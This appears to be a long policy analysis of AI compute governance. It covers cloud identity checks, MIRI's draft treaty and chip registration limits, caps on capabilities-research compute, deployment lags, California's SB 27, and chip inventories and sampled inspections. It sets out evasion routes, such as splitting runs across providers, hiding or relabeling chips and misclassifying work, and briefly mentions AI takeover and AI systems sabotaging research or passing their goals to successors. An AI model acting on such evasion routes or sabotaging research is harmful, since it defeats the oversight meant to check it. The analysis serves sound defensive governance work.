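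Network traffic helps distinguish training from serving. A large training run needs many chips with fast links between them, and in 2023 such a cluster usually sent little data outside. A cluster that serves a chatbot continually sends answers to many addresses, and its traffic often drops at night. Reinforcement learning has probably made the two harder to tell apart, because a model now spends much of its training generating answers.

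According to Heim and colleagues, a provider without access to the customer's code and data can't see what data a model is being trained on or whether the developer has run a particular safety test. For the same reason, it generally can't tell whether two jobs belong to the same model.

Heim and Egan suggest warnings when a customer reaches 50 and 80 per cent of the threshold. These work well for a customer with one provider, but a developer could divide a run of 1.2×10^26 FLOP equally among three cloud companies. Each would see 0.4×10^26, or 40 per cent of the threshold, and give no warning. The vetoed California bill SB 1047 had the same weakness, since it would have required a data centre to identify only customers who used enough compute there to train a covered model. Hyperdimensional argues that if each facility has a threshold, anyone who wants to avoid identification knows how much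 compute to use at each one.

A high threshold keeps the scheme cheap. Heim and Egan cite an estimate that banks and other financial firms in the United States and Canada spent $56.7 billion on compliance with financial-crime rules in 2022. They expect identity checks for compute to cost far less because few customers come near 10^26. But catching divided runs also requires keeping records on customers well below the threshold.

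### Adding the parts together

The simplest case is one company with several accounts. A provider can add up the compute these accounts use if it knows who owns them, so Heim and Egan want cloud companies to ask each customer to identify its key staff and its beneficial owners, the people who ultimately own or control it. Tan warns that shell companies can still hide the real owner. An ownership test also misses separate companies that cooperate on one model, and it may wrongly combine the work of independent teams in a large corporate group. Asking customers to declare which model each job is for would help with both problems. A customer who wanted to hide a divided run would then have to make several false statements, which a regulator could punish.

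Seferis and Fist propose a way to add up work over time. The provider first classes a customer's job as possible training if it is above a set level on any one of three measures: total operations, operations per second, or the speed of the links between machines. For a legal threshold of 10^26 operations, they suggest a level of 10^24 for total operations, since a run may consist of many jobs.

The provider or a central authority then adds up the compute used by possible training jobs that ran one after another, and by those that ran at the same time if they exchanged more than a certain amount of data. Somebody inspects the customer's work if the total passes 10^26 operations, or if the combined speed is high enough to finish a frontier run within three or four years, even while the total is still low. A developer therefore gains nothing by cutting a run into consecutive pieces, because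 each piece has to run fast enough to trigger an inspection if the whole run is to finish in a useful time.

Customers can try to disguise training as other work. Seferis and Fist reply that a disguise can only add activity and can't reduce the operations, speed and links that training needs, so the job still exceeds the set thresholds. This is a good argument when the training is one large job, but it doesn't help if each job is small enough to stay below all three thresholds.

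The speed test would produce many false alarms. Finishing 10^26 operations in three years takes about 1.06×10^18 operations per second, or roughly 2,700 H100s at 40 per cent utilisation. A company that only serves models to users could easily rent that many. Seferis and Fist accept the false alarms because they would rather inspect an innocent cloud customer than miss a training run, and they expect few cloud customers to be that large.

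Two of their method's assumptions are larger weaknesses: that fewer than ten cloud companies can support frontier training, and that these companies report to one another or to a common authority. The Chinese rentals that Tan describes involve providers in Indonesia, Japan and elsewhere, and any provider outside the scheme leaves a gap in the total. If half of a run of 1.6×10^26 operations takes place with such a provider, the authority sees only 0.8×10^26. Heim and colleagues therefore consider adoption by many countries essential.

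The method's other weakness is that it links simultaneous jobs by the data they exchange, so it would fail if developers could train the parts of a model almost independently. Seferis and Fist acknowledge this but thought such training unlikely at the frontier because published experiments had reached only about one billion parameters. Researchers have since trained a 72-billion-parameter model across separate sites, which weakens their argument.

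Adding up a customer's work across providers requires the providers to share information. Heim and Egan would have each provider report customers who are approaching the threshold. Private set intersection lets two companies compare encrypted customer lists and learn only which names appear on both. A provider could use it to find out that a customer near the threshold also uses a lot of compute elsewhere. Heim and Egan also suggest that providers send regional usage totals to the Commerce Department every six months. A sudden rise in small-scale use from one country might be a sign that customers are splitting up work to stay below the threshold.

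A rule about customers near the threshold would miss the three-way split, in which no provider sees more than 40 per cent of the threshold. If the developer used twelve providers, each would see 10^25 FLOP, so providers would have to report every customer at a tenth of the threshold to catch the split. Many more customers reach that level than reach 10^26 FLOP, and most have nothing to do with frontier models.

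### Privacy costs

Heim and Egan argue that their scheme involves no privacy trade-off because cloud companies already hold billing data. That is reasonable when a single company looks at its own records, but pooling the records creates a new list of who is using large amounts of compute and when. Microsoft, Google and Amazon rent out chips and also develop models or invest in companies that do, so a rival's usage figures would be valuable to them. Sending the information only to the government would reduce both this problem and the antitrust risk.

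Customers may trust the government no more than they trust a competitor. Tan notes that the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act already lets the US government collect information from American cloud companies about foreigners abroad. Chinese companies probably prefer data centres outside the United States for this reason. A compulsory register could drive more customers away, and then American authorities would see less than before. Tan also warns that foreign data centres facing heavy identity checks might switch to Chinese chips.

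Seferis and Fist suggest replacing customers' names with code numbers. This would keep a small customer anonymous among thousands, but anyone in the industry could guess which of the few companies that can afford a frontier run was using 50,000 chips.

Monitoring is most intrusive after an alarm, when an inspector may need to see code or weights to find out whether several jobs belong to one model. These are among a developer's most valuable secrets. Heim and colleagues hope that "confidential computing" will eventually let customers prove facts about a job without revealing its contents, but this needs more research. A sensible compromise would be to record only chip-hours and owners for most customers, and to ask for more information when the combined total is near the threshold.

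### A treaty limit on every cluster

Customer identification doesn't help when developers train on their own chips. Heim and colleagues would apply the same duties to companies that own their data centres, but a company or government with a secret project won't report itself. *FLOP around and find out LLM training workload size* points out that today's thresholds depend entirely on developers' own reports, which rival nations could not accept in a treaty.

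MIRI's model treaty, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis et al., 2025), tries to solve this by controlling the chips. The United States and China would lead a group of countries in banning any training run above 10^24 FLOP. Runs between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP would need approval from American and Chinese inspectors on site and could use only methods from an approved list. Smaller runs would need no permission. The cap is set at about a third of the compute used to train DeepSeek-V3, to leave a margin for better training methods.

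The draft treaty sets a lower cap of 10^23 FLOP for further training of finished models, including every model that exists when the treaty takes effect. Between 50 and 100 models had already passed 10^24 FLOP by mid-2025, and many are free to download. Governments can't take back the downloaded copies, so the lower cap is meant to keep anyone from improving them much.

To enforce these caps, the draft sets a registration limit of 16 H100-equivalents, a unit that expresses different AI chips as a number of H100s. Any larger group of connected chips must be declared to an authority. According to MIRI's *Summary* (2026), a cluster at the limit cost around $500,000 in 2025 and is about as large as one at a well-funded university laboratory. Countries would have 120 days to move all larger clusters into monitored facilities or place existing facilities under monitoring.

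The two limits are meant to work together. At 40 per cent of their peak 16-bit speed, 16 H100s perform:

16 × 9.9×10^14 × 0.4 × 31.6 million seconds ≈ 2×10^23 FLOP a year

One unregistered cluster would therefore need about five years to reach the cap of 10^24 operations. Scher and colleagues instead assume 8-bit arithmetic and 50 per cent utilisation, which make the cluster 2.5 times as fast.

| Limit in the draft | Time for one cluster, 16-bit at 40% | Time for one cluster, 8-bit at 50% |
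|---|---|---|
| 10^22 (approval needed) | 18 days | 7 days |
| 10^23 (cap on further training of a finished model) | 6 months | 10 weeks |
| 10^24 (cap on any training run) | 5 years | 2 years |

The registration limit therefore protects the main cap fairly well against a single cluster, but it protects the cap on further training much less. A small group with an openly available model could pass 10^23 FLOP within months, without owning a cluster large enough to register. Scher and colleagues say the limit might have to fall to eight H100-equivalents, which would double these times.

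Better training methods would weaken the limit further. If the compute needed for a given capability falls by a factor of three each year, the historical rate the draft cites, a 16-chip limit would have to drop to about five chips after one year and two after two years to remain as strict. Authorities would soon have to monitor ordinary computers. The draft therefore also bans research into more efficient training, a much more controversial measure than counting chips.

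The five-year figure applies to one cluster working alone. Five clusters of the same size would need one year if they could work together with no loss of efficiency. The draft forbids this, because it treats chips as a single cluster if they are "networked to perform workloads together", however slow the connection. But MIRI's *Catching illicit distributed training operations during an AI pause* (2026) concedes that the ban may be hard to enforce. Each cluster looks legal by itself, and if inspectors found one, its owner could deny that it was part of anything larger.

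Rahman's *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* (2026) concludes from a computer model that linked clusters, each below the registration limit, could together exceed every existing or proposed training threshold, though the cost would rise steeply with scale. The figures for the largest runs are uncertain because the largest published run of this kind used only 4.8×10^23 FLOP, about half the draft's cap.

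### Counting memory as well as speed

MIRI's first response was to change what the registration limit measures. The original limit counted only arithmetic speed, but a cluster's usefulness for training also depends on how large a model its memory can hold. Chips differ widely in how much memory they have for a given speed. The US export test of 2023 had a similar gap, which allowed the H20, a chip with slow arithmetic but fast memory.

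Under the new definition, owners must also register a cluster if its AI chips have more than 1,280 gigabytes of memory in total, the amount on 16 H100s with 80 gigabytes each. The more memory each chip has, the fewer chips an owner can keep together without registering. Rahman estimates that somebody trying to evade the treaty would need about five times as many sites to produce a model of the same quality.

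It is less clear how much the new limit would raise the cost. MIRI wrote in April 2026 that the cost would nearly double, while Rahman, whose full paper came out in May, gives an increase of roughly 50 per cent for a run of 10^25 FLOP. Neither increase would stop a government or a rich company. The larger number of sites matters more, because each one needs equipment, electricity and people who know about it.

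Rahman expects little trouble for ordinary users because a standard server with eight H100s has only 640 gigabytes of memory. This is less true of newer hardware, since eight Blackwell chips with 192 gigabytes each have 1,536 gigabytes. At about 18 H100-equivalents, they also exceed the original limit. As chips improve, a limit fixed in H100s will cover more single servers, which increases the number of places to monitor.

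The new definition's wording also needs work, because it refers to "accelerator memory", while MIRI explains the change as a limit on high-bandwidth memory, the fast type used in AI chips. Graphics cards for rendering films usually have another type of memory. Rahman assumes that these cards don't count, but a literal reading of the definition might include them.

### Finding clusters that nobody declared

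Under the memory limit, a hidden network would have to be larger, but someone would still have to find it. Rahman rates six possible measures by how well they would work against private groups and against states, and by the burden they would place on everyone else.

| Measure | Against private groups | Against states | Burden on others |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chip registry with location checks | High | Medium | Low |
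| Whistleblower programmes | High | Low | Very low |
| Memory limit | Medium | Medium | Low |
| Short-notice inspections | Medium | Medium | Low |
| Monitoring internet traffic | Very low | Very low | Medium |
| Limiting internet speeds | High | Low | Extreme |

Rahman recommends the first four and rejects the last two. The ratings are one researcher's judgement, and Rahman works at MIRI, which wrote the draft treaty. No measure gets a high rating against states, although they are the actors a treaty between rival powers most needs to work against.

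Chip tracking looks like the strongest safeguard because a divided run needs more chips in total than a concentrated one. If a registry covers most of the world's AI chips, it is hard to collect enough of them in secret. Location checks would make the registry more reliable. In such a check, a server at a known place sends a signal to the chip and times the reply. Because no signal travels faster than light, the delay sets a maximum distance between the chip and the server.

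The high rating depends on technology that existing chips lack. Rahman says owners can't add location checks to chips without suitable built-in software, so the gap will last as long as people use today's hardware. But Scher and colleagues think authorities could fit secure monitoring features to existing chips. They expect the features to take two to five years to develop and think fitting them could take another one or two years, provided authorities already knew where the chips were.

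The draft treaty would track new chips from the factory onwards, but for loose chips already in circulation it asks governments only to make "reasonable efforts" to monitor sales and notice new clusters. The draft expects few such chips to remain once all the larger clusters are registered. If more remain than expected, a registry could look almost complete and still miss enough old chips for a prohibited run, since the 10^24 FLOP limit is low by current standards.

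**Whistleblower rewards** work with existing hardware. The US Securities and Exchange Commission pays people who report financial offences 10 to 30 per cent of the resulting penalty. In 2026 the Senate passed a bill that would create similar rewards for reports of illegal chip exports. Rahman proposes extending such rewards to reports of unauthorised training. The draft treaty would also cancel confidentiality agreements that prevent people from reporting violations, and offer asylum to whistleblowers and their families.

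The number of sites matters because using more sites means more people know about the project and could report it. If each person who knows has a 1 per cent chance of reporting it, independently of the others, a project with 100 people has a 37 per cent chance of staying secret. With 500 people, the chance is less than 1 per cent. The memory limit could therefore make whistleblowing much more likely even if it raises the cost by only half.

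The assumption of independence is doubtful for a state project, because security services choose the staff, watch them and can punish their relatives. Rahman therefore gives whistleblowing a low rating against states. MIRI is more confident, arguing that a network would need tens of thousands of sites and that no organiser could be sure everyone would stay silent. Rahman's later paper estimates that far fewer sites would be needed, which weakens MIRI's argument.

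**Inspections** at short notice have a long history in arms control. According to Rahman, the United States and Russia carried out 18 a year at each other's nuclear facilities from 2011 to 2022. Evidence found at one site might lead inspectors to the others. But 18 inspections a year are far too few to search a country for small clusters, so inspectors would first need a tip, a suspicious purchase or a gap in the chip registry. Investigators can trace large purchases fairly easily when private companies make them in a market economy, but less easily when a state makes its own chips.

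The draft treaty requires a country to admit inspectors within 24 hours, but only after the treaty's Executive Council has agreed to the inspection. The council initially consists of the United States and China and decides by consensus. Either could therefore block an inspection on its own territory, so the medium rating against states seems too high. The other would then have to rely on its own intelligence services. Scher and colleagues think intelligence services can probably find data centres with about 10,000 H100s, but are unsure about those with 1,000 and expect real difficulty below 100.

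## A cap on the share of a company's compute used for capabilities research

A threshold on single training runs doesn't count the compute that laboratories use for experiments and for AI agents that write research code. Dean and Larsen (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, instead propose capping the share of a company's total compute that may go to capabilities research, which is work that makes AI models more capable. Each company would regularly publish how it divides its compute among uses, and an outside auditor would check the figures. Dean and Larsen call this report a verified compute allocation disclosure.

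In a blog post with the same title, Larsen and Dean (2026) roughly estimate that a 15 per cent cap from January 2027 would delay by a year an "intelligence explosion", in which AI systems improve AI faster and faster. They think a year is most likely too short to prevent an AI takeover, and want to use the time to put a more durable policy in place. They published the plan quickly and write that they are not very confident in any given detail.

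### From a log of jobs to a published share

The proposal starts with a database of every job that runs on the company's chips. Each entry records the chip-hours used (one chip-hour is one chip running for one hour), the type of chip, the time and who was responsible. Entries for research also include the code, the datasets and links to any AI agents or further jobs that the job launched. An auditor who finds an agent running 50 experiments can therefore trace it back to the project that started it. Entries for customer use record whether the company later trains on the output.

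The company then converts the chip-hours to H100-equivalents, sorts the jobs by purpose with a mixture of AI and human judgement, and estimates how much of its compute was idle. In outline, it calculates:

capabilities share = weighted chip-hours for capabilities research ÷ weighted chip-hours of the whole fleet

A chip's weight is the number of H100s it counts as. Dean and Larsen suggest publishing the results every two weeks, along with the method, the weights, an estimated error rate and any discrepancies the auditor could not resolve. The table shows the invented example from the Larsen and Dean post, before and after a company moves compute away from capabilities research.

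| Use of compute | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Capabilities research | 64% | 19% |
| Customer use that feeds back into training | 2% | 1% |
| Other customer use | 19% | 51% |
| Automatic checks for misuse | 4% | 11% |
| Non-capabilities research | 4% | 11% |
| Idle | 7% | 7% |

Customer use that feeds back into training counts as capabilities research, so the company starts at 66 per cent and ends at 20. To meet a 15 per cent cap, it would have to cut its research compute by a factor of 4.4. But the allowance grows with the company's fleet. If the fleet tripled every year, 15 per cent of it would exceed 66 per cent of the original fleet after about 16 months, though the company would still have 4.4 times less research compute than it would without the cap.

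Anthropic has already published some figures of this kind. Its *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* includes compute allocation as one of three measures, which the company plans to have independent evaluators from several organisations monitor. Wheatley (2026), in *Anthropic details practical metrics to help monitor the speed of AI development*, quotes the company's view that compute is "among the most verifiable inputs to the AI R&D process". In the week of 13 to 20 July, safety work used about 6 per cent of Anthropic's AI research and development compute, and research done by AI used about 12 per cent, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July* (2026). These are shares of research compute only, so they don't show whether the company would meet a cap set as a share of its total compute.

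### Different chips and idle chips

A large developer usually owns or rents several kinds of chip. The sample log in the proposal lists chips from Nvidia, Google and Amazon. Each chip's value in H100-equivalents depends on which property the company compares. Nvidia's H20, for example, could count as 0.15 H100-equivalents by arithmetic speed or 1.19 by memory bandwidth.

Suppose a company does capabilities research on 20,000 H100s and serves customers on 100,000 chips like the H20. Research takes 57 per cent of its compute if the chips are weighted by arithmetic speed, but 14 per cent, just under a 15 per cent cap, if they are weighted by memory bandwidth. This mix of chips is extreme. In a fleet of H100s and newer Blackwell chips, the choice of weights barely matters, because a Blackwell chip has about 2.3 times the H100's arithmetic speed and 2.4 times its memory bandwidth. Publishing the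 weights, as Dean and Larsen recommend, would at least show when a company had chosen weights that favour it, and a single table of weights for the whole industry would prevent companies from doing so.

Chip-hours also do not measure how heavily each chip is used. Suppose capabilities research takes 15 per cent of the available chip-hours at 50 per cent utilisation, other work takes 78 per cent at 20 per cent utilisation, and the remaining chips are idle. Research then performs 32 per cent of all operations. Both 15 and 32 per cent are defensible figures for research's share, because counting operations better reflects how much computation research received, while counting hours reflects how much of the fleet was unavailable for other work.

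Idle compute includes spare chips kept to replace broken ones, chips that are out of service and new racks not yet in use. In the example it counts towards the total, which gives companies a reason to own chips they don't use. A company with a million H100-equivalents could use 150,000 for capabilities research under a 15 per cent cap. A delivery of 200,000 more would raise its allowance by 30,000 before the new chips did any work. Leaving idle chips out of the total would avoid this, though a company could then run pointless jobs on them so that they counted.

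Unlogged jobs can also be mistaken for idle time. Over two weeks, 100,000 chips provide 33.6 million chip-hours. If the log accounts for 31.2 million, counting the other 2.4 million as idle would include any unlogged jobs. If a third of that 7 per cent idle share were really capabilities research, a company that reported a capabilities research share of 15 per cent would have a true share of 17.3 per cent. Measuring idle time separately on each chip would reveal such a gap.

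### Work with more than one purpose

Training a model to find security flaws in a company's own software may also make the model better at programming in general. Dean and Larsen count all of such a job as capabilities research if it has any positive effect on capabilities, even if it also helps safety. But they define non-capabilities research as work with "minimal" effects on capabilities, so a job with a very small positive effect fits both definitions. They acknowledge that a crisp definition is hard to give, but they think the exact wording matters little as long as companies can't use exempt compute in ways that greatly improve capabilities.

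Westover and Sheffield (2026), in *How should we define "capabilities activities" for the purpose of pacing?*, begin with the simplest definition, which counts everything an AI company does as a capabilities activity. This definition would be easy to apply and very hard to game. But they want companies to be able to use their remaining compute for safety, and they want outsiders to have access to the models, because access spreads power and information about what the models can do. So they exempt several types of work, including "narrow safety activities" and "narrow product development". They would consider dropping one or both of these exemptions if examiners find them hard to judge.

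Westover and Sheffield want a rule that slows AI progress substantially even when companies adjust or relabel their work to avoid it, and that reasonable experts would mostly apply in the same way. They don't claim that their definition identifies exactly the work that improves AI, because the boundaries are too fuzzy. For the rule's purpose, they consider counting harmless work as capabilities research (a false positive) much more acceptable than exempting work that speeds up AI (a false negative).

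A company might report 15 per cent capabilities research and 11 per cent exempt research. If half of the exempt research improves capabilities, the true share is 20.5 per cent and the cap has failed. If a strict examiner instead moves half of it into the capped category by mistake, the company has only 9.5 per cent left under the cap for real capabilities research, and AI progress slows more than planned.

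That second mistake could still do harm, because the misclassified safety work would compete with capabilities research for the same allowance, and a company might cut the safety work first. In *Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting*, Casper, Bailey and Schreier call for accounting standards that reduce gaming without discouraging developers from reducing risks. A strict classification reduces gaming but gives developers some reason to do less safety work, unless the rule also sets a minimum for it.

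Westover and Sheffield treat activities that need very little compute as negligible. This saves examiners a lot of work and is reasonable for a rule about compute, even though a good idea may take little compute to test. Examiners should add up related jobs before deciding whether they are negligible, since thousands of small experiments can belong to one large project.

### Outside compute and customers' conversations

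A company's log does not include research that others do on their own chips. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI used about 10 to 15 per cent of the world's working AI compute at the end of 2025, and that the five developers with the most resources together probably used less than half. Disclosures by those five would not cover the rest. If a company with a million H100-equivalents reports using 15 per cent of them for capabilities research, and also benefits from research done on another 60,000 elsewhere, the research behind its models uses the equivalent of 21 per cent of its fleet.

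In the ordinary course of business, a company may buy training data that a supplier generated on its own chips, or adopt a method that a start-up has published. Few people would count the published method against the company's cap, but most would probably count research that the company commissioned. The purchased data falls between these cases, and the buyer may not know how much compute went into it, a problem that also arises under the EU's rules.

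Customer use does appear in the log, but some of it later becomes training material. Dean and Larsen count customer use towards capabilities if the company trains on the conversations or on paraphrases of them. Before the shift in their example, this applies to 2 of the 21 percentage points of compute used for customers, almost a tenth. Customer use then rises to 52 points, and a tenth of that would use up about a third of a 15 per cent allowance. The company trains on conversations that account for only about 1 point, so it has become much more selective about which ones it uses.

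When a conversation takes place, the company may not know whether it will later use it for training. If it decides in June to train on conversations from March, it has already published the March figures and has to correct them or add the compute to June's. Some customers also have agreements under which the company keeps no copy of what they send. The log then contains a token count but no transcript, so an auditor can't read the conversations to find out what the work was for.

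### Low figures without a false entry

Dean and Larsen worry particularly about outside compute and generous classification because these can lower the reported share without deliberate deception, an effect they call "Goodharting". A fixed allowance gives research managers a reason to describe a borderline project as product development, or to buy something they used to make themselves. Each decision may be defensible. Suppose 10 per cent of a company's compute goes to projects that two fair-minded examiners would classify differently, and a neutral examiner would count half of it as capabilities research. A company that counts none of it reports a share 5 percentage points lower than the neutral examiner would, even though its log contains no false entries.

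Dean and Larsen recommend that the company state in its report that it is not doing these things. It would first make the statement in the safety framework that California's SB 53 requires, and then, as soon as possible, in a document that carries real legal liability, such as its financial disclosures. They expect this to make chief executives and boards check the figures carefully before they sign. That would help against carelessness and plain misstatement, but less against generous judgements, which a board may sincerely share. They also accept that executives could still lie, or that staff could conspire without the leadership's knowledge.

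### Auditing and the 6 per cent error

*Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool* (Lifland, 2026) says an auditor has to confirm both that the compute they can see follows the published allocation and that the company has no other compute.

Random sampling suits the first task well. Dean and Larsen want each report to describe, say, 30 non-capabilities projects, drawn at random in proportion to the compute they use. If a tenth of the supposedly exempt compute were really capabilities research, 30 independent draws would have a 96 per cent chance (1 − 0.9^30) of including at least one project from that tenth. If it were a fiftieth, the chance would be 45 per cent per report, with 26 reports a year. The auditor would still have to recognise the project as capabilities research, and so should compare the description with the code and data in the log.

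Sampling can't find work that was never in the log. To find it, the auditor needs a complete inventory of the company's chips, backed by physical checks that none are missing, and some way of learning about research done elsewhere. *A system overview for near-term, low-trust AI compute verification* predicts that checking only aggregate figures, such as the proportion of compute used for training, won't be enough for agreements between rivals such as the United States and China. An auditor inside a company can check the individual jobs behind the published share, but a rival government may not get that access.

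Dean and Larsen argue that their basic method is too weak to verify a slowdown, because companies would be under strong pressure to evade it. A company under a cap can do more capabilities research for each percentage point it hides, so it has much more to gain from misreporting than a company that only has to publish how it divides its compute. They argue that additional auditing measures could keep the error at about 6 per cent even under this pressure.

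The 6 per cent is a forecast for an auditing system that does not exist yet, and the summary of it does not specify what it is a percentage of. If it means points of the company's total compute, a reported 15 per cent could be 21 per cent, which is 40 per cent over the cap. If it means 6 per cent of the reported share, the true figure could be at most 15.9 per cent. The first meaning is more plausible, since hidden or misclassified compute is naturally measured against total compute. The second would also require an audit accurate to within one point, which would be remarkable against a company that was trying to mislead the auditors.

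Even at 21 per cent, the company in the example would have cut its capabilities compute by a factor of 3.1 instead of 4.4, which would keep much of the reduction. The error matters more for trust between competitors, because a company at 21 per cent has 40 per cent more research compute than an equally large rival at 15 per cent, and their published figures would look the same. To guarantee a true share of at most 15 per cent, a regulator would have to set the limit at a reported 9 per cent, and honest companies would lose two-fifths of the research they were meant to keep.

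### Delaying the use of new models

Another group of proposals restricts which models a company may use for its own AI research, instead of how much compute the research gets. *Comparing AI R&D compute caps and deployment lags* (elifland and romeo, 2026) distinguishes two versions. Under a deployment lag, the company may use only models that are at least a certain number of months old, or that are no more capable than its models were that long ago. Under a freeze, it may not use any model above a chosen level of capability. AI does a growing share of the research, so a company limited to weaker models should make slower progress.

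The proposed delays vary widely. AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* suggested perhaps nine months. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) that the company would experiment with waiting 14 days before using each new frontier model for capabilities research. Brinton's *If it's not safe for the public* would allow only publicly released models for internal research. Brinton calculates that Anthropic's internal models were on average about 5 points ahead of its public ones on a capability index between late February and late September 2026. Brinton concedes that the rule alone would not be enough to control the pace of AI.

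Lifland argues that checking a lag takes the same kind of records as checking a cap, though a lag looks easier because nobody has to calculate a percentage. An auditor has to confirm that no internal job is running a restricted model, which means accounting for all the company's compute and separating internal work from customer use. Customers may already have access to the new model, so the auditor also has to make sure that they aren't using it for AI research whose results go back to the company. The company might also be using a competitor's newer model for its own research.

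Lifland's argument is convincing about the log and the chip inventory, but enforcing a lag doesn't require everything in the disclosure. A research job that uses a restricted model breaks the rule whatever its size, so the conversion to H100-equivalents and the size of the fleet no longer matter. But hidden compute may be a bigger problem under a lag. A company that hides 1 per cent of its fleet under a cap gains about one percentage point more compute for research. Under a lag, the same 1 per cent might be enough for the newest model to plan experiments that the company then runs openly, which could help its research much more.

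elifland and romeo rate caps as similarly good or slightly better, and would ideally combine the two. A cap takes effect at once. A lag has more effect later, since a nine-month-old model is a much greater handicap when AI is improving very quickly. AI Futures Project adds that a lag postpones the time when AI systems could sabotage research or give the next model their own goals. The names are those of Eli Lifland and Romeo Dean, and Dean co-wrote the proposal for the cap, so the comparison is not a neutral one. But they consider the two policies close enough to support whichever proves significantly more feasible.

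The think tank IFP proposes a conditional slowdown. Policymakers would specify in advance which kinds of automated AI research are likely to pose severe risks, and would encourage companies to move resources to other work only if a threshold was exceeded. This avoids giving up the benefits of faster progress before there is a serious danger. Companies would still need working logs and audits before the threshold was crossed, because setting them up afterward could take too long.

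### Both limits in one California bill

Senate Bill 27, which Senator Josh Becker introduced in California in December 2026, would cap the share of compute that the largest developers can use for frontier AI research from April 2027. It would also impose a lag, requiring them to wait before using a new frontier model in that research. The bill does not yet specify the percentage or the waiting time. In *Analyzing SB 27*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), who have advised one of the bill's sponsors, strongly support it but find serious weaknesses.

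Lifland and colleagues have two main concerns. One is that the limits will come too late or be too mild. The other is that the limits depend on an ordinary compute threshold. The cap and the lag cover only models trained with more than 10^25 operations, so a company could do its research with smaller ones. Lifland and colleagues think training methods are probably improving fast enough for a new model below the threshold to outperform the older, larger models that a lag of several months would allow. They recommend removing or revising the exemption for smaller models.

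The bill also counts operations and lets each developer choose how to measure them. In the earlier example, where capabilities research took 15 per cent of the chip-hours, a developer would report 16 per cent if it multiplied the hours in use by peak speed, and 32 per cent if it measured the operations its chips performed. Lifland and colleagues note that developers with a wider mix of chips have more room to lower their figures, which makes the rule unfair as well as easy to exploit.

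Start-ups could do AI research with a large developer's models without waiting and without using any of the developer's allowance, and Lifland and colleagues worry that the results will get back to the developer. A breach could bring a daily fine of up to $1 million or an unspecified percentage of worldwide revenue, whichever is greater. But the compute reports would not be independently verified until October 2028, 18 months after the cap takes effect, and the regulator would have no power to audit them before then.

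## Inspecting chips, tracing reinstalled hardware and checking workloads

An auditor who samples a company's compute log can check only the chips and jobs that the log includes. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) therefore splits verification into confirming that declared compute did what its owner reported and ruling out undeclared compute. A company might run undeclared jobs in a data centre that inspectors already visit, or keep chips in a building they don't know about. Methods that catch one of these often miss the other. A chip inventory doesn't show what the chips compute, and a complete record of the jobs in one data centre doesn't reveal a forbidden job that ran somewhere else.

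### Keeping track of chips between counts

Suppose inspectors count 100,000 chips at a company in January and 95,000 in July. To know whether any are missing, they have to work out how many there should be:

expected count = last count + deliveries − transfers elsewhere − chips destroyed

Inspectors take most of these numbers from the company's paperwork. The company may report that 5,000 chips failed, or that it retired them or stored them as spares. Some chips declared faulty work well after a small repair, and others never had a fault. If all 5,000 were working H100s and the company reinstalled them at another site, they could perform 10^25 operations in about two months at 40 per cent utilisation.

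A company can also hide missing chips by moving others between inspections. For example, it might declare 40,000 chips in each of two halls after sending 10,000 from the second hall to a secret site. Inspectors count 40,000 chips in the first hall on Monday. Overnight, the company moves 10,000 of them to the second hall, so inspectors count 40,000 there on Tuesday. They record 80,000 chips, although the two halls hold only 70,000.

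Unique chip identifiers would prevent this double count, because the inspectors would see the same 10,000 numbers twice. A registry could track each chip from the factory to its destruction. According to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026), such a registry would need engineering work but no fundamental research. It would have few factories to cover, since fewer than two dozen made advanced chips in 2023.

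A printed number is easy to move to another machine, though. In March 2026 US prosecutors charged three people with conspiring to divert AI servers worth billions of dollars to China (U.S. Department of Justice, *Three Charged With Conspiring To Unlawfully Divert U.S. Artificial Intelligence Technology*). The indictment alleges that the defendants and others placed non-working replicas in warehouses in South-East Asia to make inspectors think the real servers were still there. It also alleges that, before a Commerce Department inspection in December 2025, one defendant and a broker used a hair dryer to remove and reattach labels and serial-number stickers (*How prosecutors allege Supermicro-linked employees and associates diverted AI servers to China*, 2026). Fortune (2026) reports a further allegation that the replicas fooled the department's audit.

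A number that comes from the chip itself is harder to fake. Nvidia fuses a secret key into each H100 during manufacture, so an inspector could send the chip a fresh random message and check that it signs the message with the right key. A replica without the key would fail. But a real chip at another site could sign the message over a network connection, and a government that obtained the keys from the manufacturer could copy them. Engineers may eventually be able to identify a chip by tiny accidental differences in its circuits, which are much harder to copy. Ansari notes that this technique still needs research into its security and feasibility.

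Tamper-evident seals are cheaper and show whether anyone has opened a server since the last visit, but technicians break them during ordinary repairs, and a capable state may learn to forge them. The working draft *A system overview for near-term, low-trust AI compute verification*, by Naci Cankaya of MIRI, treats seals as a helpful extra and relies mainly on cameras, sensors or guards.

Inspectors can also count the chips in every hall at the same time, or forbid the owner to move chips until the count is finished. Either method stops the owner from moving chips ahead of the inspectors, but simultaneous counts need many teams and a ban on movement interrupts the company's work. Both can miss chips that are in transit or under repair. If the owner knows the date in advance, it can also bring chips back from a secret site for the day.

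Location checks time a chip's reply to a signal, so they don't require a visit. Ansari cites an estimate that a worldwide system would need several dozen servers at known places and cost less than $1 million over several years. But the checks are too coarse for an inventory of halls. A reply that takes one millisecond shows only that the chip is within 150 kilometres, which may confirm the country but can't distinguish between two buildings on one site. Chips that are switched off don't reply, and inspectors most need to find the chips that the owner calls broken, retired or spare.

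An inspector probably has to monitor those chips in person. The inspector could record each chip when it fails, keep it in a sealed store and be present when a technician repairs or crushes it. This takes a lot of staff time, especially if the repair shop is abroad. A broken chip may also be unable to sign a message, in which case the inspector has to trust its markings, and the owner could hand over a worthless chip under a good chip's number. Counting every chip at full capacity until an inspector has seen it destroyed would reduce the temptation to do this. Honest owners would lose some of their allowance to broken chips, but that seems tolerable if failures are rare.

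### How many checks are enough

Inspecting every chip in a large data centre takes a long time, so inspectors would normally check a random sample. If a fraction *f* of the chips is missing or misused, a single random check misses the problem with probability 1 − *f*. All of *s* independent checks miss it with probability (1 − *f*)^*s*, so the chance of finding at least one bad chip is:

1 − (1 − *f*)^*s*

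If *f* is 1 per cent, the chance of detection with 300 checks is 1 − 0.99^300, or about 95 per cent. The table, based on Cankaya's figures, shows how this chance changes with the number of checks.

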